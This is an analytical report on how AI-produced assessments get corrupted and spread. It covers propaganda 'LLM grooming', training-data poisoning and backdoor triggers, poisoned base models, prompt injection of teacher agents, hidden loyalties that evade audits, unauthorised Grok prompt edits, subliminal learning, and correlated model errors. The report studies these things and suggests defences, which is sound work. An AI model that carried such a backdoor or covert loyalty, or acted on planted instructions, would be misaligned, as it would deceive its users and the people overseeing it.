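Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They argued that it was writing for chatbots rather than people, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". The tactic could put false claims into a model's training data or into the pages a chatbot retrieves. Their organisation, NewsGuard, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, with innocent, leading and malicious versions of each question. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda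 tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in about 34% of answers, refuted it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower figures. They put 13 English prompts to four chatbots, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, but only four used them to support disinformation. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions meant to get around safety filters, and for counting claims that a chatbot repeated only to flag them as disinformation.

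Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a subject uses whatever sources it finds. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda links for all kinds of prompts. But all 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

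That doesn't rule out grooming, because someone who invents a story both creates a void and fills it. No reputable outlet reports an event that didn't happen, at least until the story is prominent enough to debunk. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. Their results are better evidence that the network has limited reach than that it doesn't intend to influence AI. Lautman, citing Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents, describes a separate Russian organisation's plans for imitation Wikipedias and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. Those plans are evidence of intent too, but they don't show that anything worked.

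Later tests that focused on data voids found that chatbots repeated many of the claims. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large to questions about contested or false claims. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers. Claude presented it as true in 28% of those, or about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in 48%, or about a third of all its answers. When GDI asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened, Mistral's answers ranged from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

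The think tank Demos studied how five AI models handled claims from one EU-sanctioned Russian organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

Researchers chose these questions because they expected problems, so the results don't show what an ordinary user would see. The largest test of more ordinary questions came from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. In September 2026, bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* quoted the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, as saying someone had most likely poisoned language models about Latvia's elections. He added that a similar test in another country hadn't produced such results.

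The centre's full report in November, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), reached a different conclusion. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the Latvian election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. But these sources didn't become more common before the vote, and they also appeared in 20.9% of the answers in Russian about Sweden's election. The researchers attributed the pattern mainly to how assistants choose sources and not to a coordinated operation.

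The 34.6% resembles NewsGuard's figure, but it counts citations rather than false claims, and the answers were generally factual. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that across both elections only 44 of 4,531 hostile citations, about 1%, came from the Pravda network. The assistants were far more likely to cite established sources such as Russia's foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik. Only 42 of the 773 answers that used selected Russian state media named the outlet in the main text.

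Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids don't explain all of this. Wording also had an effect. Defence24 reports that 80% of answers cited a hostile source when the question was about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights. Even if contradicting evidence exists on such subjects, an assistant that searches in Russian may not retrieve it.

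GDI tested Claude with and without a blocklist of 191 known propaganda sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference). Blocking the sites couldn't add the missing reports that would have contradicted them.

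## Corrupting the model or the operator that produces the analysis

The assessing agent's verdict on the pump controller can be false even if every page about the controller is accurate and nobody has altered the documents the agent reads. The fault may lie in the agent's model or in the instructions from the firm that runs it. A reader who follows the citations will find sound sources, and could at most notice that the verdict doesn't follow from them.

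### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of a model's training text from the public web, so anyone who can publish there can try to influence the model. Attackers often try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In the pump case, the trigger might be the controller's name. Every product that runs on the model would then give corrupted answers about that controller and normal answers about everything else. An outside reader could catch this only by asking an unrelated model the same question or by testing the device.

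Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to implant a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

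The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

It's less clear what this means for the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Position*), nearly 60 times the most that Souly's team used. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one would take more documents. Teaching a model to give a plausible but false safety verdict might well take more. Souly's team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training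 survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

IAPS's policy paper *AI Integrity* reports the one claimed case outside the laboratory. In 2025, according to the paper, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and this text let users get around the model's safety restrictions. If so, one person created this backdoor without access to DeepSeek's systems. But changing what the model refuses to do is different from making its analysis wrong.

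### A compromised base model

Many developers fine-tune a base model that someone else has published. The publisher, or an intruder who alters the published files, can therefore affect every developer who builds on that model and everyone who reads their products' output. Thompson's altered compiler spread in much the same way.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied this route and two others. Their backdoors made an agent leak private information when a trigger appeared. They set out three threat models:

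- A supplier of training examples includes some poisoned ones, and the developer fine-tunes on the whole set.
- A publisher releases a base model that already has a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- An attacker controls a web page or tool that a "teacher" agent uses while the developer records its work to train a smaller "student" agent. Planted instructions mislead the teacher, and the recording becomes a lesson for the student.

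All three attacks worked on both of the standard agent tests the researchers used. The backdoor in a published base model still activated more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. A prompt injection that misleads the teacher model has a lasting effect on the student model trained on the teacher's recordings. That training raised the share of tasks in which the student obeyed the planted instructions from 17% to 100% on one test and from 41% to about 92% on the other.

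The compromised agents mostly did their ordinary work as well as clean ones, so a developer who only tracked performance would see no problem. Most of the existing safeguards the researchers tried either missed nearly all the poisoned material or raised too many false alarms to be usable. The best filter caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings without flagging any clean ones, but it would still have left 372 poisoned samples. In another test, 225 were enough for a backdoor to begin to work.

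However, the backdoored base models were trained on data in which a quarter or half of the examples were poisoned. A malicious publisher can poison that much of the data, but someone posting on the web can't. Leaking data also leaves network traces, which a false verdict wouldn't. Outside readers often don't know which base model produced an assessment, or that two assessors are using the same one.

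### Hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty covertly advances some party's interests while appearing to work normally. A simple backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour, but a loyal model would have to judge when and how to help. If the assessing agent were loyal to the manufacturer, it might judge clear cases honestly and favour the manufacturer in close ones. Each verdict would be defensible, so a reader would need many verdicts on rival products, and an independent record of which devices later failed, to detect the bias.

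Whoever controls training is best placed to plant such a loyalty. That could be the developer's staff or a government that has broken into the developer's systems. The loyalty could affect any output in which the favoured party has an interest.

Researchers have built backdoors many times, but there is far less evidence for hidden loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with narrow hidden loyalties. They trained three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% where the user lacked such views, and at most 1% where the politician was someone else. Auditors who could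 only converse with the models rarely found the loyalty, but a monitor that read the training data did pick out poisoned examples.

The researchers trained these models on about 60,000 artificial conversations to recognise one kind of situation and favour one beneficiary, which is still close to a backdoor. IAPS judges that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a patron across all kinds of work, though they may acquire these soon. The case for taking such broad loyalties seriously therefore rests on motive and on where capabilities are heading. A threat model can include them, but should list them as an assumption, separate from backdoors, which researchers have shown to work.

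A model can also favour a party without anyone having planned it. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained why its chatbot Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the instructions to stop this. A reader who saw only the answers couldn't have told whether someone had built in this bias on purpose.

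### An operator who changes the instructions or the ranking

The operator is the firm that runs a model for its users. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software adds to every conversation. One employee with the right access may be able to change these instructions, and the change takes effect at once without retraining the model.

This happened to Grok, which answers public questions on X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Without retraining the model or altering a source, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025)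 describes one such question, about a baseball player's statistics.

Neowin reports that the change bypassed xAI's normal review process and that the company didn't say who was responsible. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. These explanations come from the company, and outsiders couldn't check them. Outsiders could see the pattern in the answers, though, and they noticed it quickly because the subject kept turning up where it didn't belong. An edit that only softened verdicts on one manufacturer's products would have been much harder to spot.

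xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. That helps only if the published text matches what is running. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed an instruction from its prompt, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. Willison found that a line which xAI blamed for the antisemitic answers didn't appear anywhere in the published history. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand. In 2026 Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products, so readers of most other systems can't make even this comparison.

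An operator can also change the ranking, meaning the order in which a system retrieves documents. If the firm behind the pump assessment moved critical test reports below the point where its agent stops reading, the agent would draw a reasonable conclusion from a skewed selection, with real citations and accurate quotations. The change would affect every question to which those reports were relevant. A reader might find the missing reports with an ordinary search, but would first have to suspect that they existed.

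Restoring the old prompt or ranking fixes only future answers, not the assessments that the system has already written.

### When AI output becomes training data

Those assessments may also end up in the training data of later models. The earlier worry about this was model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose that one field report in 10,000 mentions an unusual fault in the pump controller, and a model generates 1,000 reports at that same rate. There is about a 90% chance that none of them mentions the fault. If none does, a new model trained only on those reports can't learn about the fault, and neither can a later model trained only on its output.

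The researchers tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model's perplexity was 34. When later generations were trained without any original text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

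Later work suggests that catastrophic model collapse may be avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They point out that many of the alarming results assume developers throw away all real data after each round, when in practice developers keep it and add to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that accumulating real data reduces the problem. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse severely even when data accumulates, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as collapse, since a model that has stopped improving may still be useful.

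Schaeffer and colleagues accept that losing rare data is a real threat, and this threat matters most for shared analysis. It can happen without an attack, and it leaves the reader with an assessment that omits an unusual fault.

Subliminal learning passes a trait from one model to another through training data that contains no visible sign of the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune a student model on the remaining replies, and the student often comes to prefer owls too. In the original work, this required the teacher and student to share a base model.

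Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and that it usually faded if the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. Feng and colleagues dispute the first conclusion. After tuning the learning rate separately for each setting, they found that the effect grew stronger as they restricted the training more tightly. With about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Producing the effect by training all the weights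 took far more data. Even if Nief and colleagues were right, their finding would be only mildly reassuring, because many developers use LoRA.

Results also conflict on whether the two models must be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models that began training from different random weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the basic effect but found essentially no transfer in Ministral. For now, the most likely case is a developer training a new model on the output of an older one from the same family.

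Training on a model's outputs can pass on backdoors and skills as well as preferences, even when the outputs seem unrelated to them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which nobody could recover from a published report. But in another test, a student trained on only the text of a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The researchers call their results an existence proof and say that the amount of transfer depends heavily on the set-up.

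The experiment closest to shared analysis is what Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer. A teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to reveal the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still pick it up, sometimes even when they come from a different model family. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the filtered answers, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading the data closely. A developer who wanted to remove a bias towards one pump manufacturer therefore couldn't rely on deleting every training text that names the company. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and blocks subliminal transfer of animal preferences without harming the student's other work.

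## Why readers accept a corrupted claim and mistake repetition for confirmation

However the pump verdict became false, it does no harm until somebody accepts it. Most readers have a good reason to accept it, because an agent can read an assessment in seconds, while an engineer might need a week to test a controller properly. If all 1,000 utilities ran their own tests, it would take about 20 years of engineering work to check one small device.

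Marchal and colleagues point out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so people have to depend on scientists, journalists and other experts. AI agents lengthen this chain of dependence, since the agent a person relies on may itself rely on other agents. It is sensible to trust an assessor that is usually right, even though this means accepting some errors.

### A false passage among honest agents

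In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some agents read something false but none tries to deceive the others. They had a language model write false passages that pointed to wrong answers to 1,142 questions about common sense, morality and general knowledge. Three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) then answered the questions with and without a passage.

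Since any extra text might distract a model, the researchers also tried four kinds of control passage:

- a true passage that supported the right answer
- an unrelated passage from Wikipedia
- a false passage written for a different question
- filler text of the same length with no real content

The relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. The unrelated passages and the filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points, apart from one drop of 19, and the relevant true passage raised it. The false passage had much the same effect whether it read like a rumour, a hoax or a plain statement. So the models treated the passage as evidence, as most readers treat a shared analysis, and weren't just confused by having more to read.

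The researchers then put three copies of the same model into a debate and gave the false passage to one, two or all three of them. For comparison, they took a majority vote among three copies that had read the same passages but never talked to each other. With one misinformed agent, debate never did significantly better than this vote. On the moral questions, debate followed by a vote did 7 to 12 points worse than the vote alone for all three models. Debate can therefore look robust to a single misinformed agent because the other two outvote it.

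Debate helped when two or three agents had read the false passage, by up to 24 points under voting, although one model, Llama 3.3, gained in only some of these cases. But when all three had read it, the group still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing.

The misinformed agent gave the intended wrong answer in its first turn in 30–64% of the debates where it was the only misinformed agent. After the first turn, peers who disagreed with it were less likely to adopt its answer than that of another dissenting peer, partly because the other dissenter was usually right. The error still spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers much more often. Disagreeing peers adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

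In groups of five, only 10–36% of the agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one, so informed majorities won mostly by outvoting the misinformed agents rather than convincing them.

When all three agents had read the false passage and then voted, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points. The warning did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never helped.

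For the debates, Becker and colleagues used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading. On two of the three tasks, these passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the others, so the debate results apply to unusually effective misinformation. But the models could often answer the questions without help. A purchasing agent that knows nothing about a new controller has less basis for rejecting a false verdict about it.

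### Lost conditions and shared origins

A claim can also become false on its way to the reader. Suppose an assessor didn't test a controller's remote maintenance feature, so the assessment says that the controller is safe to connect if the utility turns that feature off. A brief shortens this to "assessed as safe to connect". The next author reads only the brief and has no reason to suspect that a condition was dropped. Each document might look like a fair summary of the one before, but a utility that leaves remote maintenance on is relying on a claim that nobody tested.

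Citations can mislead in a similar way. A briefing might cite five documents in support of the controller: the original assessment, three briefs based on it, and a trade article that quotes one of the briefs. To find this out, a reader has to open all five and follow their citations, which takes the time they hoped to save by reading the briefing. If the documents don't name their sources, the reader may not be able to find out at all.

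A reader who misses the common origin will overestimate the strength of the evidence by an amount that can be calculated. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the assessor is four times as likely to write "safe" about a safe controller as about an unsafe one, a "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 4. A purchasing agent that starts with even odds multiplies them by 4 and gets 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the controller is safe.

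Suppose the agent instead finds five briefs, all copied from that report, and counts them as independent. It multiplies the odds by 4 five times and gets 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. The correct probability is still 80%, because the briefs repeat the report's "safe" verdict whether or not it is correct. If the utility requires 95% confidence before it connects a device, this mistake alone would lead it to connect this one.

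A copy does add some evidence if its author checked the claim. If the author of one brief would have caught a false verdict a quarter of the time and refused to repeat it, the brief has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.75, or about 1.33. That raises the odds that the verdict is true from 4 to 1 to about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. But readers rarely know whether an author checked the claim, and an attacker can publish any number of unchecked copies.

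### Information cascades

Readers who never count the same evidence twice can still make the same mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens through an informational cascade, which begins when it makes sense for someone to copy earlier decisions whatever their own evidence suggests.

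In their simple model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, and can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. Someone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a fair coin.

Suppose utilities are deciding in turn whether to buy the controller, and each has evidence that is right two times in three. Utility A follows its own evidence, so utility B can infer that evidence from A's choice. If B's evidence agrees, B makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and B tosses a coin. If A and B both buy, utility C should buy too, even if its own evidence is against the controller. Utility D then can't infer C's evidence from C's purchase, so D and every later utility are in the same position as C was. If A and B choose differently, C learns nothing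 from them and the process starts again.

If the controller is in fact unsafe, A and B can both end up buying it in two ways:

- Both have misleading evidence, with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- A has misleading evidence, B has correct evidence, and the coin tells B to buy. The probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/9.

The probability of a wrong cascade is therefore 2/9. By the same method, the probability that both reject the controller is 5/9, and the probability that they split and the process restarts is 2/9. A cascade eventually starts, and it is wrong with probability 2/7, or about 29%. If utilities with balanced information followed their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, this figure would be 20%.

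A utility that ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time. With the coin toss, 1,000 utilities that watch each other do barely better, because they see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that if people could see all the earlier signals, their shared belief would get arbitrarily close to the truth.

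Cascades in this model are fragile because nobody in them is very confident. A utility with contrary evidence should put the probability that the controller is safe at only 56% after two purchases, and still at 56% after 1,000. A single public test result could change its decision. But if the utility double-counted by treating each purchase as fresh evidence, it would be almost certain that the controller is safe, and the same test result might not change its decision.

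### What several sources are worth

Copied briefs have no independent value and truly separate tests have full value. Most sources are somewhere in between, and a standard formula from statistics gives the effective number of independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance (the typical squared error) by n. Averaging helps less when the errors are correlated, and the formula gives the number of independent estimates that would reduce the variance by the same amount. Ten sources with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. Adding more sources can't raise this number above 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

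Several researchers have measured r for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by small models.

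| Source | Sources counted | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates, at the correlation between different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

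The three frontier models come from three different companies and were much more accurate than the open-weight judges, but they shared more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

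Random choice is a weak baseline for judging agreement between models, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But tempting answers are part of the problem because they can lead several models to the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

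Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it was the one most of 100 people gave, and deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so the gap may be smaller for questions with a definite answer.

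Even r can understate the risk that every model in a group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but a shared assessment could easily concern a question that every model gets wrong.

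The highest correlation comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions about future events, whose outcomes were already known, to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors correlated at 0.77, and Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. I would not read too much into that comparison, 

because an event that surprises everyone puts all the forecasts wrong in the same direction, however independent the forecasters are. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had carried over to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch, and found no significant effect. The test was too weak to rule one out, and Metaculus forecasters were considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

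### Monoculture

If every reader relies on the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, r is close to 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is better than each alternative.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but the two hires would be better on average if both firms ranked the candidates themselves. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own ranking would have given it a fresh opinion about who was best. Sharing the algorithm doesn't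 make the hires worse if it is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking gives the firms the two best candidates.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. In a related model of hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The paradox also depends on employers competing for the same candidates, whereas two utilities can buy the same controller without competing for it.

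The main effect of monoculture on the utilities is that their errors coincide. Suppose an assessor is wrong about 5% of controllers. If all 1,000 utilities use it, they are all wrong about the same devices. With 1,000 independent assessors of equal accuracy, about 50 utilities would be wrong about any given controller, and the different verdict reached by the other 950 might alert those 50. The average utility is wrong equally often in both cases, but when all of them share one assessor, an intruder who knows of a controller flaw it missed can reach far more water systems.

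### When a second model adds evidence

A second model adds evidence to the extent that it would have given a different answer if the first model were wrong. Suppose two models each judge 80% of safe controllers and 80% of unsafe controllers correctly, and both call the pump controller safe. If the controller was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, one such verdict raises the odds that it is safe to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the models' errors are independent, two verdicts raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the errors correlate at 0.5, both models call a safe controller safe 72% of the time and an unsafe one safe 12% of the time. The odds are then 6 to 1, or 86%, so the second verdict adds much less than an independent one would.

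Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee much independence. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that process both images and text, errors correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. Hossain and colleagues got a bigger benefit by mixing models of different strength. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges were almost uncorrelated (0.07), and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

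More independent evidence didn't always produce better decisions, because the open-weight judges were also wrong more often. On the same questions, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own reached 93.3%. On a second set, about safety, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Chen similarly found that combining models rarely beats the best single one, and that the gains come from combining models that fail on different questions.

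All of these measurements concern mistakes that models made on their own. If two models read the same false page, their errors can be almost perfectly correlated even if they have nothing else in common. In the knowledge-graph experiment by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, nine models from three companies accepted the same planted claim almost every time. A second model that also reads the manufacturer's page can catch a mix-up between two model numbers, but it can't show that the page is true without evidence from somewhere else, such as the controller's source code or a test of the device.

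Disagreement is useful even between closely related models. If one classifies the controller as safe and the other as unsafe, at least one is wrong, and the utility has a reason to pay for a test.

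## How a corrupted claim spreads

Some readers get a false verdict directly from the assessment, and others get it from something that an earlier reader wrote after accepting it. If the assessment is popular, the verdict can cause widespread harm even if no reader repeats it.

### Broadcast and onward spread

In the pump example, 600 of the 1,000 purchasing agents (60%) adopt the verdict directly. Each adopter's brief has three readers, each with a 20% chance of adopting the verdict, so one adopter leads to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 further adopters on average. This average is the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists use for the average number of people one infected person infects.

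The 600 direct adopters cause 360 more at the next hop, then 216, then about 130, and so on. As long as there are always new agents to read the briefs, the series adds up to:

total = direct adopters / (1 − R) = 600 / (1 − 0.6) = 1,500

Because R is below 1, the spread dies out, but by then 900 agents have adopted the verdict without reading the assessment. If each brief had four readers instead of three, R would be 0.8 and the total would double from 1,500 to 3,000. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) shows that the total grows faster as R approaches 1. Starting from a single fault, the average total is two if R is 0.5, ten if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. At R = 1 or above, the formula no longer applies, and the claim can keep spreading until no readers are left.

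In the example, halving the share of direct readers who adopt the verdict would halve the total number of adopters, to 750. Halving R instead would leave about 857, and stopping onward spread would still leave 600. When R is 0.8, halving R is more effective, leaving 1,000 adopters compared with 1,500 from halving direct adoption. Whether it is better to protect the original assessment or the briefs depends on how close R is to 1.

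A higher R also puts a larger share of adopters far from the source. With R = 0.6, 92% of all adopters are direct adopters or within four hops of one, but with R = 0.8, only 67% are. The path inside a single system can also be long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error entering and showing. One of those steps might be an agent sending a belief to another agent in the same system, so what looks like a single hop from outside can contain several.

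Russo studies AI agents that write code in the same repository and separates two kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. In the first, several pieces of code fail because they all call one faulty function, and repairing that function repairs them all. In the second, an agent builds another agent's error into its own code. For example, one agent's change wrongly drops the last day of a billing period, and a second agent alters its own code to match in response to a failing test. The second agent's code now reports 30 days for March, and will still do so after somebody fixes the original mistake. The same distinction applies to purchasing agents. An agent that looks up the assessment for every order will get the corrected verdict, but if an agent has written the old verdict into a brief, that brief can keep spreading the error after the assessment is corrected.

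### The model in *From Spark to Fire*

The pump calculation treats all adopters alike and ignores who reads whom. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of one false claim through a network of agents that work in rounds. Their model has four ingredients:

- The adoption probability, s, is the chance that a given agent has adopted the claim by a given round. The average of s over all the agents is the coverage.
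- The network matrix, A, is a table with a row and a column for every agent. It has a 1 where the row's agent reads the column's agent, and a 0 everywhere else.
- The transmission probability, β, is the chance that one adopter's output makes a given reader adopt the claim in the next round.
- The decay rate, δ, is the chance that an adopter drops the claim during a round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

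For each agent, the update from one round to the next is:

new s = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × (chance that at least one upstream adopter convinces it)

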